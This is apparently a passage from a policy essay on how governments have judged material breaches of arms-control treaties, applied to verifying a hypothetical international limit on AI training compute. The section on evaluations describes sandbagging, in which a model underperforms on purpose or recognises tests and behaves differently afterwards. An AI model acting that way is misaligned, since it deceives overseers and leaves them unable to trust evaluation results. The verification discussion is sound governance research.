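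The example supports tolerating small deviations, but not mild punishment in general. In a related 1992 passage, reproduced in *green porter model and aps1986* (yyasuda, 2010), the economist David Pearce argues that punishing a wider range of outcomes less severely generally makes cooperation less efficient, because it separates good behaviour from bad less well. B should therefore let weak evidence pass, respond firmly to strong evidence, and end the suspension once it has lasted long enough to deter.

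Green and Porter's reasoning concerns ambiguous evidence, whereas an overrun of 28 hours may be small but proven. Even a proven overrun can be ambiguous, however, because B may not know whether A's government intended it. *Arms Races and Cooperation* (Downs, Rocke and Siverson, 1985) includes problems of control, along with imperfect intelligence and problems of interpretation, among the uncertainties that complicate arms races. A company in A might, for example, exceed the threshold against its government's orders. Tolerance makes sense for a first small overrun of this kind, but much less for one that A's government ordered.

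Limiting the length of a suspension also reduces the risk of escalation. Posner and Sykes warn that a state that considers retaliation excessive will treat it as a new violation and retaliate. Downs and Rocke (1990), in *Tacit Bargaining, Arms Races, and Arms Control*, argue that tacit bargaining, in which governments influence each other without formal negotiation, is especially important for maintaining treaties. A could reasonably see a six-month suspension of B's reports as a response to a particular violation, but it might see an open-ended suspension as a decision to leave the treaty.

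People do not always limit punishment in this way. *The Role of Information and Monitoring on Collusion* tested Green and Porter's theory in an experiment and found that permanent price wars described the participants' behaviour better than temporary ones. Governments that want a suspension to end should therefore agree on its maximum length when they write the treaty, before either has a grievance.

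## What governments have called a material breach in arms control

Few arms-control treaties specify the response to a violation, so governments usually decide how to react, and what to call the violation, after they discover it. They have alleged many violations but rarely called one a material breach. The fullest record of how officials choose between the two terms comes from the Reagan administration, which argued for months about a Soviet radar. The United States has since declassified much of that debate.

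### The radar near Krasnoyarsk

Under the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up nationwide defences against each other's nuclear missiles. Both stayed exposed to retaliation, so neither had much reason to strike first. The treaty also restricted large phased-array radars, which can track many objects at once. These radars can give early warning of an attack, but in the right place they might also help direct interceptors at incoming warheads. The two states could therefore build early-warning radars only on the edge of their territory, facing outwards. Because these radars take years to build, each side expected an illegal one to give it early notice that the other was preparing a nationwide defence.

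In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia. The Soviet government had approved it in September 1979 as part of a plan to modernise its warning network, according to Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*. It was too large to hide, so the two governments argued about its purpose. The Soviet Union claimed that it would track objects in space, and the treaty allowed radars for that purpose anywhere. But in a note of December 1986, which George Washington University has published in translation, the Soviet official Vitaly Katayev conceded that the radar "contradicts" the treaty because its antenna faced the interior.

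The harm was much less certain than the violation. In *Soviet Noncompliance With Arms Control Agreements*, Reagan (1987) told Congress that the radar closed a major gap in Soviet warning coverage and that, together with other activities, it suggested preparations for a nationwide defence. The Central Intelligence Agency was more doubtful. Robert Gates, the head of its analysts, told Congress that an enemy could attack these large fixed radars directly and that nuclear explosions might blind them, as Gordon (1986) reported in *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'*. The analysts disagreed about whether the radar was suited to missile defence. Members of Congress who visited the site in September 1987 found it shoddily built and unlikely ever to be used for missile defence, according to the Los Angeles Times (1987). The State Department replied that nothing they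 saw changed its conclusion that the radar was a violation.

The Soviet Union's gain from the inland site was mundane. A legal site in the far north, such as Noril'sk, had brutal weather and no infrastructure. Michael Krepon's *Krasnoyarsk* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019) quotes two former Soviet experts who recalled that the inland site was chosen for economic reasons. In September 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted to the Americans that the installation was an early-warning radar, built there for convenience and to save money. Podvig judged that even the gap the radar was meant to fill was not serious, because only certain submarine missiles in the Pacific could have exploited it, and they were unsuited to a disarming first strike.

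### The debate of July 1988

The ABM Treaty required a review every five years, and the next was due by October 1988. Reagan had to decide whether to declare the radar a material breach. His national security adviser, Colin Powell, set out the law in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Powell)*: the definition in Article 60, the International Law Commission's view that only serious breaches should count, and the American Law Institute's requirement of a "significant" violation. All the agencies agreed that the ban on such radars was essential to the treaty. On a literal reading of Article 60, violating that ban would therefore have been a material breach.

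Reagan's advisers nevertheless disagreed about whether the radar was a material breach, as the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting* show. The Defense Department, the director of central intelligence and the head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency thought it was. In their view, the finished construction had already used up warning time that the treaty was supposed to guarantee. The State Department and the Joint Chiefs of Staff disagreed. General Robert Herres, speaking for the Chiefs, said there could be no material breach "until the radar goes on the air", because nobody would know its characteristics before then. He added that the United States would still have plenty of time after that, while Soviet engineers calibrated it. The State Department's lawyer, Abraham Sofaer, also thought that a radar not yet in operation was not a material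 breach.

The two groups disagreed about when the harm began. One thought it began when the concrete was poured, and the other thought it would begin when the radar worked, which intelligence officials estimated was three to four years away.

Several advisers cared more about the consequences of a declaration. Max Kampelman, a senior arms negotiator, called "material breach" "magic words that signal an intent to withdraw", and nobody in the meeting proposed leaving the treaty at once. The veteran negotiator Paul Nitze feared that Moscow would use the Vienna Convention's procedures to tie the United States up for years, although Washington had signed the Convention but not ratified it. John Whitehead of the State Department added that the Soviet Union was better placed than the United States to break out of the treaty. But Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci warned that if Reagan did not act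 in such a clear case, no later president would. Attorney General Edwin Meese said the issue was not political, because the radar either was a material breach or was not, but when someone brought up Sofaer's opinion a few minutes later, he said it was "not a legal issue; it's a political issue".

Reagan stopped just short of declaring a material breach. After the review, on 31 August, the United States' *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988) called the limits on such radars "essential provisions" and the radar a "significant violation of a central element". That meets even the American Law Institute's stricter definition of a material breach. But the government said only that it would "have to consider" declaring one, and that it would sign no new strategic arms treaty until the Soviet Union had dismantled the radar.

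In the same statement, the United States complained of a smaller violation. Soviet workers had moved parts of an ABM radar and a related van to an electronics plant at Gomel, outside any permitted area. The rule they broke, like the one on early-warning radars, was meant to prevent a nationwide defence. Reagan's report had called the move a violation but said the equipment was unlikely to be there to defend Gomel. The United States reserved its right to respond and did not mention material breach in connection with Gomel.

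The Pentagon then looked for a suitable response to Krasnoyarsk. *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Carlucci* forwarded eleven options, including keeping some old missile submarines in service and deploying 50 more land-based missiles. All had drawbacks, and Carlucci saw only limited military use in any of them. His department also advised that a proportionate response would not require a declaration of material breach. Two days before leaving office, Reagan wrote in his diary that there was no time to change "serious breach" to "Material Breach" (Office of the Historian, *Editorial Note*).

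The Soviet Union still dismantled the radar. Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the station was an "open violation", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. Mikhail Gorbachev wanted a treaty on strategic arms, and the United States refused to sign one until the radar was gone. This gave him a reason to give it up that a declaration alone would not have.

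People who were not responsible for the consequences used the term more freely. A panel advising Reagan had already accused the Soviet Union of "material breaches" of half of its 26 arms agreements, according to Time's *A report on arms infractions*.

### Militarily significant violations

Early in 1988, senators considering the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty had wanted to know how good its verification had to be. Nitze gave them a standard that explains much of the argument in July. He called verification effective if the United States could detect any "militarily significant" violation in time to respond and "deny the other side the benefit of the violation", but he did not promise to catch every violation.

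Suppose a state needs 100 illegal missiles to change the military balance and can build 25 a year. Its rival would notice after two years and need one more year to put a defence in place. By then the violator would have 75 missiles, too few to change the balance, so verification would be effective by Nitze's standard even though the first 50 went unnoticed. If the rival took four years to notice, the violator would have 125 missiles before the defence was ready, and verification would have failed. In a real case, officials must estimate how fast the violator's advantage would grow, how soon they would notice it, and how long they would need to cancel it out.

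In arms control, the military advantage that the violator gains is also the other side's loss, so the standard combines the gain test with a test of expected harm. It does not require that any injury has occurred or that anyone put a monetary value on the danger.

The standard helps a government decide whether to accept a treaty. It is not part of the definition of material breach, but officials who have judged a treaty's verification by this standard tend to judge violations by it too. Herres did so when he said there would still be time to respond after the radar was switched on. His opponents were also considering the time left to respond when they said the Soviet Union had already used up some of it.

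Reagan publicly took a stricter line, telling Congress in his 1987 report that "No violations of a treaty can be considered to be a minor matter". The violations in that report included Soviet underground nuclear tests that had let radioactive matter drift across the border, contrary to the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963. The amounts posed no calculable risk to health and had "no apparent military significance". The United States protested, objecting above all to the Soviet refusal to discuss the matter, but kept the treaty.

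Small violations can still matter if they accumulate or if the violator is testing how much it can get away with. Secretary of State James Baker kept Nitze's standard when he presented the START treaty to the Senate in 1992, and added that verification should reveal patterns of marginal violations that posed no immediate risk.

### The 9M729 missile

In 2018 the United States declared Russia in material breach of the INF Treaty, accusing it of developing a new prohibited missile, the 9M729 cruise missile. The 1987 treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whether nuclear or conventional, and the two sides had destroyed more than 2,600 of them.

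In *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, Coats explained how Russia had disguised the tests. The treaty allowed a state to test a longer-range missile from a fixed launcher on land if it meant to base the missile on ships or aircraft. Russia tested the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to well over 500 kilometres, then tested the same missile from a mobile launcher to less than 500 kilometres. Each series could pass as legal by itself, but together they gave Russia a mobile ground-launched missile with a forbidden range.

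American officials therefore had to show that both series of tests involved the same missile, partly from intelligence they did not want to publish. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018) reports that they gave Russia the names of the companies involved and the coordinates of the tests. Russia did not admit the missile existed until the United States made its designation public in 2017. Russia then said the missile's range was legal, and in January 2019 gave it as 480 kilometres. CSIS's *US to Suspend INF Treaty Obligations* reports an American estimate of 2,500 kilometres.

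In 2014, the United States had publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty. The treaty banned flight tests as well as deployment, so under the literal reading, Russia would have been in material breach from the first illegal test. President Obama's officials pressed Russia to comply and kept the treaty in force. By the time the Trump administration declared a material breach, Russia had deployed four battalions with nearly 100 missiles, according to Western officials cited by CSIS. Coats said the missiles posed a direct threat to most of Europe and parts of Asia. He also said Russia had wanted to benefit by keeping the United States constrained while it quietly built an illegal force.

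Congress had required the President to determine whether Russia was in material breach. In October 2018, before any such finding, Trump announced that the United States would leave the treaty. European allies wanted time for a last attempt to save it. According to DW, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo declared Russia "in material breach of the treaty" on 4 December and gave it 60 days to comply. NATO foreign ministers supported the finding and said the missile posed "significant risks to Euro-Atlantic security".

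When the 60 days ran out, on 2 February 2019, the United States suspended its obligations because of the material breach, citing customary law. It also gave six months' notice of withdrawal under the treaty's supreme-interests clause, and the treaty ended on 2 August. The declaration of material breach therefore freed the United States only six months earlier than withdrawal alone would have, and the Pentagon did not fly a missile of forbidden range until 18 August. Russia also suspended the treaty, and its foreign minister claimed that the United States had been in breach since 1999 because some American drones resembled banned missiles (Behles 2019, *Russia Announces Suspension of Nuclear Arms Control Treaty with the U.S*).

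The White House (2019) also gave a reason for leaving that was unrelated to Russia's conduct, which was that China and Iran, which were not parties, each had more than 1,000 missiles in the forbidden range. Allies who would have preferred to keep the treaty agreed that Russia had broken it, so the accusation was not merely a pretext. Still, the withdrawal seems to resemble earlier cases in which states denounced a treaty for other reasons and cited a violation. The wish to match China helps to explain why Washington acted on the violation in 2018 and not in 2014.

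### False declarations in Iraq

The United Nations Security Council treated Iraq's refusal to admit inspectors as a material breach in its own right. When a state turns away inspectors, other governments can no longer tell how close it is to having a weapon, even though the refusal itself does not give it one.

After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the UN Security Council set the terms of the ceasefire in resolution 687 of April 1991. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its nuclear weapons programme, and missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. It also had to declare what it had and admit inspectors. In June, inspectors tried to photograph trucks carrying uranium enrichment equipment that Iraq had not declared, and Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots.

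The Council responded in August with resolution 707. It condemned Iraq's "serious violation" of its duties to disclose and cooperate, and found that this was a material breach of the parts of resolution 687 that had established the ceasefire and the conditions "essential to the restoration of peace and security". The Council mentioned both the gravity of the violation and the importance of the provisions, the two ideas in the dispute over Article 60. It did not claim that Iraq had used a weapon or gained a military advantage since the ceasefire.

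The Council went further in Resolution 1441 of November 2002, deciding unanimously that Iraq "has been and remains in material breach", in particular because it had failed to cooperate with inspectors. The resolution gave Iraq a final opportunity to comply and 30 days to submit a complete declaration of its weapons programmes. It also specified that false statements or omissions in the declaration and failure to cooperate fully would constitute a further material breach. Lawyers have disagreed about whether the "and" made both necessary. Either way, the definition included duties to provide information, and the absence of weapons at a site would not excuse Iraq for refusing to let inspectors in.

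Iraq delivered about 12,000 pages in December, and the United States quickly declared the omissions in them a further material breach. Inspectors found no stockpiles of banned weapons, but found that Iraq's Al Samoud 2 missile had flown up to 183 kilometres in tests, 33 kilometres over the limit. They ordered Iraq to destroy these missiles, and it began doing so on 1 March 2003. The Council did not treat the extra range as a reason to end the ceasefire.

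The United States, Britain and their allies invaded Iraq on 20 March 2003. Their main legal argument relied on Security Council Resolution 678 of 1990, which had authorised force to free Kuwait and restore peace in the region. They claimed that the ceasefire had only suspended this authority and that a material breach revived it. The United States, Britain and France had already bombed Iraq in January 1993, after the Council's president, speaking for its members, warned of serious consequences for material breaches. The UN Secretary-General accepted at the time that they had a mandate for the bombing.

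In 2003 most of the Council rejected the argument. Under resolution 1441, inspectors and governments had to report any further breach to the Council "for assessment", and it would then meet to "consider" the situation. France, Russia and China took this to mean that the Council would decide what to do. Just after the Council adopted the resolution, the American ambassador had told it that the text contained no "hidden triggers" and no "automaticity", but also that it did not stop any state from defending itself or enforcing UN resolutions. Britain's Attorney General, Lord Goldsmith, advised on 7 March that a second resolution was the safest legal course, but that there was a reasonable case for acting without one. Ten days later he told Parliament that the authority to use force had revived.

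Critics of the war have the better argument on this point. The Council set the terms of the ceasefire, and if individual members could declare it over, they could use force that a majority of the Council opposed. Article 60 does not justify the invasion either. It did not govern the resolutions, which are not treaties, and a material breach under it permits states to stop performing a treaty, not to invade.

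American investigators later concluded that Iraq had no stockpiles of banned weapons when the war began. Iraq had still failed to disclose and cooperate for much of the previous twelve years. Of all the episodes, this one shows most clearly that a breach can be material under a test based on the importance of the provision, even when the danger inferred from the breach did not exist.

### New START

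Russia also refused inspections under New START, the 2010 treaty that limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, but the United States responded differently. The two sides had paused inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022 Russia exempted its sites from inspection, complaining that sanctions and travel restrictions prevented its inspectors from working in the United States. In January 2023 the State Department told Congress that Russia was violating its duties to admit inspectors and to meet in the treaty's joint commission. A month later, President Putin announced that Russia was suspending the treaty but would stay within its numerical limits.

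The United States called the suspension "legally invalid" because the treaty had no suspension clause and, in the US view, Russia had no other ground for suspending it. The United States could plausibly have declared a material breach, since inspections were central to the treaty and the International Court of Justice had accepted in the Namibia opinion that a duty to report can be essential. Instead, the United States chose countermeasures. From March 2023 it withheld the half-yearly data on its forces, and in June it stopped notifying Russia of the status and location of missiles and launchers, withheld flight-test data and revoked the visas of Russian inspectors. It told Russia in advance and stressed that it could reverse all these steps. Like Russia, it kept to the limits on warheads and launchers.

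Washington had a strong reason to be cautious, because suspending the whole treaty would have freed Russia from limits it was apparently still observing. The State Department judged in its report covering 2024 that Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for parts of the year, but had not gone far above it. Under Nitze's standard, the United States could tolerate the loss of inspections for a time, with growing uncertainty about the exact count, because it could still detect a large build-up by satellite and other means.

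In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a formal extension or a successor, and neither side had terminated it for breach.

### The return of sanctions on Iran

The negotiators of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal wrote their own trigger for restoring sanctions. Iran agreed to limit its uranium enrichment and accept close inspection, and other governments lifted sanctions. The United States regarded the deal as a set of political commitments rather than a treaty, so Article 60 did not govern it. Security Council resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal, let any participant notify the Council of what it believed to be "significant non-performance". UN sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. As permanent members, Britain,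 France and the United States could each veto that vote and so ensure that the sanctions returned.

The word "significant" requires some judgment of seriousness, but neither the deal nor the resolution defined it. The complaining state needed only to believe that the condition was met.

The United States was the first government to try to invoke the mechanism, in 2020. It had left the deal in 2018, while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to its limits. Iran began to exceed them a year later. Almost all the other members of the Council replied that the United States was no longer a participant, and the sanctions did not return.

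Britain, France and Germany used the mechanism on 28 August 2025. The International Atomic Energy Agency estimated that in mid-June Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, in violation of the deal's limit of 3.67 per cent. By the agency's usual measure, that was enough for about ten nuclear weapons if enriched further. Inspectors had also been unable to check the stockpile since Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June.

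The three governments had tolerated serious violations for years, and they acted when they did largely because the mechanism was due to expire on 18 October. On 19 September only four of the Council's fifteen members voted to keep the sanctions lifted. A Russian and Chinese proposal to delay the decision by six months also received four votes. The sanctions returned on the night of 27 September, since the mechanism was automatic and could not be vetoed. Iran, Russia and China rejected this as invalid, arguing that the Europeans had broken their own commitments and skipped the deal's dispute procedure. In October they declared that resolution 2231 had expired, while Western governments enforced the restored sanctions.

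Negotiators had based the limits on time, much as Nitze would have. They wanted Iran to need about a year to produce enough material for one bomb, so that other governments could detect the attempt and stop it. By 2025 Iran's stockpile had cut that time to weeks or less. European governments could therefore call the violation significant without proving that Iran had decided to build a bomb.

### The test that fits the record

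The provision test fits these decisions much better than actual harm, which explains almost none of them. Each time a government or the Council found a material breach, or came close to finding one, the violation concerned a central limit or the information needed to check it. Nobody had to show an injury that had already happened. The Krasnoyarsk radar never operated, Russia had not fired the 9M729 at anyone when Pompeo made his declaration, and resolution 707 was about concealment.

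But governments have not always declared a material breach when an important provision was violated. American officials agreed in 1988 that the Soviet Union had violated an essential provision, but they did not declare a material breach. They waited more than four years to declare one over the 9M729, and they responded to Russia's refusal of inspections with countermeasures instead. Governments have also considered how large the violation was, whether the violator would correct it, and what military advantage it might bring. The American Law Institute's version of the test, which requires a significant violation of an essential provision, describes this practice better than the literal reading does.

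The evidence for that conclusion has limits. A state may keep a treaty after a material breach, so its silence does not prove that it thought the breach immaterial. The July 1988 debate is the only recorded case of officials saying that the violation of an essential provision was not material, and others in the room disagreed. Most of the detailed evidence is also American, because the United States publishes more of its deliberations than Russia or China does.

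Politics influenced how governments responded to a violation more than whether they found one. Critics of Reagan's arms policy agreed that the radar was illegal, and allies who hoped to save the INF Treaty agreed that the 9M729 violated it. Whether a government used the term "material breach" depended mainly on whether it wanted to leave the agreement. Reagan's advisers feared that the term would commit them to leaving, Trump had already decided to leave, and the Biden administration wanted to keep Russia under the warhead limits. On Iraq, the Security Council agreed to use the term but then split over who could act on it, and that split mattered far more than any difference between the tests.

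## What can be observed of compute, training and evaluation

Satellites found the Krasnoyarsk radar years before it could have operated, and inspectors established how far Iraq's missiles had flown. A forbidden training run is much less visible, because from the outside a data centre training a model above the limit looks much like one running a model for customers. What State B can prove about State A therefore depends on which duty A has broken and how much access A gives B's inspectors.

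Researchers disagree about how soon governments could verify an AI agreement. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report by Harack, Trager and colleagues for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, concludes that states cannot verify rules on data-centre computations today but could after five years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart (2024) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute are more hopeful in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They think states could probably verify many agreements even if they needed to start very soon, given strong political will and some cooperation from the inspected states.

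Much of this disagreement comes from different assumptions. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume a worst case in which algorithms improve fast, developers can spread training over many small sites at little cost, and the rules cover even the secret computing of armies and intelligence agencies. Scher and Thiergart are more willing to let inspectors walk through data centres and, if necessary, read the code. Such access can make up for immature technology, but a government may refuse it to protect its secrets. The five years in the Oxford estimate begin only when governments start serious work.

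Scher and Thiergart estimate the development time for each method separately:

| Method | What it would show | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Registry and on-site counts | Declared chips are where A says they are | Under 1 year |
| Chips that report their own location | Roughly where each chip is | 2–4 years |
| Limits on data links between groups of chips | The chips cannot easily join a large training run | Under 1 year |
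| Power and network patterns, checked once against the code | The chips are still doing approved work | Under 2 years |
| Re-running samples of declared work | A's records of its computing are true | 1–5 years |
| Digital fingerprint of the model | The tested model is the one in use | 1–4 years |

### Finding and counting chips

Compute is the easiest of the three to observe, because chips are physical objects and few factories can make the advanced ones (fewer than 20, by Scher and Thiergart's count). *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) adds that only three firms make the fast memory these chips need and only one makes the most advanced machines for printing their circuits. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a declared data centre, then use cameras and spot checks to make sure it stays there.

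Chips that firms have already sold are harder to find. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, but its catalogue of large data centres covers only 15 per cent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, who draw on Epoch's data, expect that more work would trace much of the rest and leave about a million chips unaccounted for. That is ten times as many as in the cluster from the earlier example, which could reach 10²⁷ FLOP in 116 days. Nothing suggests that the missing chips are all in one place, but B could not rule out a large hidden cluster from sales records alone.

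B could also look for the buildings. A site with about 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, draws around 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. In one study of satellite images, a classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every one below. Smaller sites have the same air-conditioning as hospitals and offices. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10-megawatt figure comes from this single study and that intelligence agencies may do better. They think nobody could confidently rule out a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if its owner were hiding it, although hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult.

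The invented agreement requires A and B to declare clusters of more than 10,000 chips, which is close to the smallest size that satellites can reliably find. With the chips in the earlier example, a cluster of that size would need more than three years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. If A hid such a cluster, it would therefore be violating the agreement long before it could use the cluster to exceed the threshold, and B would have time to find it.

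Future chips could help inspectors locate them by answering signals from servers around the world. The delay in each reply limits how far the chip can be from the server. Each chip would prove its identity with a secret key stored inside it. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips protect these keys well enough against a determined government, and they estimate that better-protected chips would take at least two years.

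### Showing that a training run did not happen

Even when B knows where A's chips are, it must find out what A is using them for. Training a model and running a finished one (inference) use the same basic arithmetic. Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting. A records what every chip did, inspectors confirm as many of the entries as they can, and B then checks whether the unconfirmed chip-hours would be enough for a forbidden run.

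Suppose A declares a cluster of 100,000 chips. In a year it has 876 million chip-hours available, and a run of 10²⁷ FLOP takes 278 million. Inspectors can rule out such a run by confirming how a little over 68 per cent of the hours were used. If the cluster has 500,000 chips, they must confirm almost 94 per cent. The more computing power A has relative to the threshold, the smaller the share of hours B can leave unconfirmed.

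Inspectors could confirm an entry by repeating a small sample of the work in a data centre that both governments trust. This may be the most informative method, because it can also reveal which data and design A used. But A would have to hand over its code and model, and neither government yet has a data centre that the other would trust with them.

Limiting the links between chips reveals much less about A's work. Chips in a large training run constantly exchange updates, but chips that answer text questions need to exchange very little outside small groups. A could keep its chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between them. Inspectors would check the cables and install cameras without seeing any code. Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the best options if governments need verification soon. But slow links might also prevent permitted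 work on images or video, and developers are learning to train models over slower connections.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) arranges the available methods in six layers, each of which could in principle verify an agreement by itself. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure properties such as power use. The other three rely mainly on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The paper, which RAND published before formal peer review, concludes that a state could probably get around the technical layers until engineers make substantial progress. It also estimates that replacing 4 million H100s, if they turned out to be insecure, would cost $120 billion.

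The layers that rely on people could start much sooner. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 to its Gemini models, so a government would have to keep many people quiet. Baker and colleagues warn that it might use a small, loyal team instead, and that automation could reduce how many people it needs. Such a team would weaken several layers at once, because people who lie convincingly in interviews are unlikely to become whistleblowers. B should therefore be cautious about treating these layers as independent when estimating its chance of detecting a violation.

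Monitoring declared clusters well doesn't help much if A can train elsewhere. Suppose B has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a forbidden run on a declared cluster but only a 20 per cent chance on a hidden one. A will prefer the hidden cluster. To deter a violation worth $200 million to A, B would then have to threaten a loss of more than $1 billion, compared with more than $250 million for a run on the declared cluster.

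Koopmanschap and Barten reach a similar conclusion. They expect searches for hidden chips to fail first as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls, and are more confident about supervising declared sites. If inspectors cannot tell what the chips at a declared site are doing, they can cut the power and check that it stays off. But Scher and Thiergart point out that a shutdown could be very disruptive, because the same chips may be supporting essential services. A shutdown also would not show whether A had already completed a forbidden run.

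### What counts towards the limit

To apply a limit in FLOP, inspectors need to know which operations to count. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, a developer declares a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, although its chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. Suppose a run in A needs 0.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP without repetition and its chips perform 1.2 × 10²⁷. A has violated the threshold only if the treaty counts the repeated calculations. The invented agreement counts the total number of operations in the run, which favours B, but A could argue that repeated calculations do not make the model more capable.

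Measurement error adds to the uncertainty. If the inspectors' estimate could be up to 10 per cent too high, only an estimate above 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP would prove that A had crossed the threshold. The cluster of 100,000 chips needs almost 12 days to perform the extra 10²⁶ FLOP. A 28-hour overrun is a material breach on the literal interpretation of Article 60, though possibly not on the stricter one, but B could not prove it unless A's own records showed it. When B has to rely on outside measurements, it can therefore prove only fairly large overruns on either interpretation.

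Outsiders know even less about closed models, whose developers keep the models and their training records private. Outsiders estimate the training compute by multiplying the number of chips by the speed each chip sustained and the length of the run. If each of these three true values could be 25 per cent above or below the estimate, a run put at 10²⁷ FLOP might have used between about 0.4 × 10²⁷ and 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Such an estimate might justify a request for inspection, but it could not prove that a run close to the limit had crossed it.

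### Why a fixed limit changes its meaning

As algorithms improve, developers need fewer operations to train a model of a given ability. A fixed limit of 10²⁷ FLOP will therefore allow more capable models each year. The draft agreements in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison set the ban at thresholds from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousandfold range.

How quickly the limit becomes less effective depends on the rate of progress, which is uncertain. The table follows a model that needs 10²⁷ FLOP to train when A and B sign the agreement. At that point, a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips would take 3.2 years to train it. The rates of progress are assumptions, and chip speed stays constant.

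| Compute needed for the same ability halves every | FLOP needed three years after signing | Time on 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 409 days |
| 1 year | 1.25 × 10²⁶ | 145 days |
| 6 months | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 18 days |

At all three rates, A could train the model without breaking the threshold after three years. At the fastest rate, it could do so in less than three weeks on a cluster so small that the agreement does not require A to declare it and satellites might miss it. Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could prevent the spread of a particular AI capability indefinitely. They suggest that verification should instead cover the most advanced models, so that governments have time to prepare defences before others can build models with the same capabilities.

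Training compute may also become a poorer guide to danger. Scher and Thiergart expect substantial risk from further training of finished models and from the way people run them, and a limit on the original training run would not control either. They add that some very large runs may eventually be safe if developers can show good evidence for it.

These changes affect the provision test. Hall observed that violating a clause that has lost its importance seldom frees the other party. If A exceeded the threshold five years after signing, it could argue that the limit was no longer essential, since anyone could by then train a dangerous model with far less compute. B could answer that a run above 10²⁷ FLOP would now produce a far more capable model than the one the parties had feared. B has the better argument as long as larger runs still produce more capable models. But that argument depends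 on how dangerous such models are, which a lawyer applying the provision test would not otherwise have to consider.

### Testing the right model

Scher and Thiergart set three requirements for an evaluation that another government could rely on. Inspectors must test the right model, both sides must be able to protect their secrets, and the test must measure what it is meant to measure. They consider the first two nearly solved in theory for basic evaluations, though existing hardware may not be secure enough. Meeting the third requires lengthy scientific work.

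A chip can identify a model by calculating a short digital fingerprint of the model's internal numbers and code. If the fingerprint is the same during the test and in later use, so is the model. A sealed area of the chip can run only the test program both sides have approved, so that B does not see A's model and A does not see B's questions. Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute has tried confidential testing of this kind with the developer Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. When Scher and Thiergart wrote, the sealed area on Nvidia's H100 worked on only one chip at a time, and Nvidia had not designed it to resist advanced physical attacks.

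Developers often change a model between testing and release. Any change alters the model's fingerprint, so inspectors could not use it to tell a small correction from the substitution of a different model. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping a secure record of every change, which would show how much the released model differs from the tested one. The agreement would still have to specify how much change requires a new test.

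### Why a clean result may prove little

Tests can give much stronger evidence that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. If a model breaks into a practice network during a test, it has shown that it can. If a test finds nothing dangerous, the testers may have lacked the time, access or skill to bring out everything the model can do. They may also have overlooked some dangers altogether, and others appear only when a model interacts with the outside world.

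The model may also perform badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A developer could train it to do this, or it might do so without anyone intending it. Scher and Thiergart think it may be impossible to prove that testers have seen the full abilities of a sufficiently advanced model. If a model can tell a test from ordinary use, it can behave well in the test and differently afterwards. The fingerprint would then prove that A released the model that inspectors had tested, but not that it would behave the same way.

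Suppose one in five models of a certain kind is dangerous, and a test exposes nine in ten of the dangerous models that don't recognise it and never raises a false alarm. If no dangerous model recognises the test, a clean result lowers the chance that the model is dangerous from 20 per cent to about 2 per cent. If half the dangerous models recognise the test and hide what they can do, the chance falls only to 12 per cent. If nine in ten do so, it stays above 18 per cent, and B has learned almost nothing. B does not know what share of dangerous models would recognise the test, so it cannot calculate how far to trust the result.

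B could look for other evidence, such as signs that A's companies or armed forces are using a far more capable model than any it has reported. Scher and Thiergart think wide use in the economy would often be noticeable, but B might miss two of the most important uses, cyber operations and developing further AI.

### Proving a violation under each test

Under the provision test, B must prove that A did something the agreement forbids or failed to do something it requires. This is easiest when A refuses an inspection, because B's own inspectors witness the refusal. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could define a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, and that nuclear inspectors may already treat one as a sign of something worse. A hidden cluster is also fairly easy to prove once B finds it, because inspectors can count the chips. Exceeding the training threshold is the most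 important violation, but it is much harder to prove. B's best evidence may therefore be of breaches of ancillary provisions, and B will need to persuade others that those provisions are essential.

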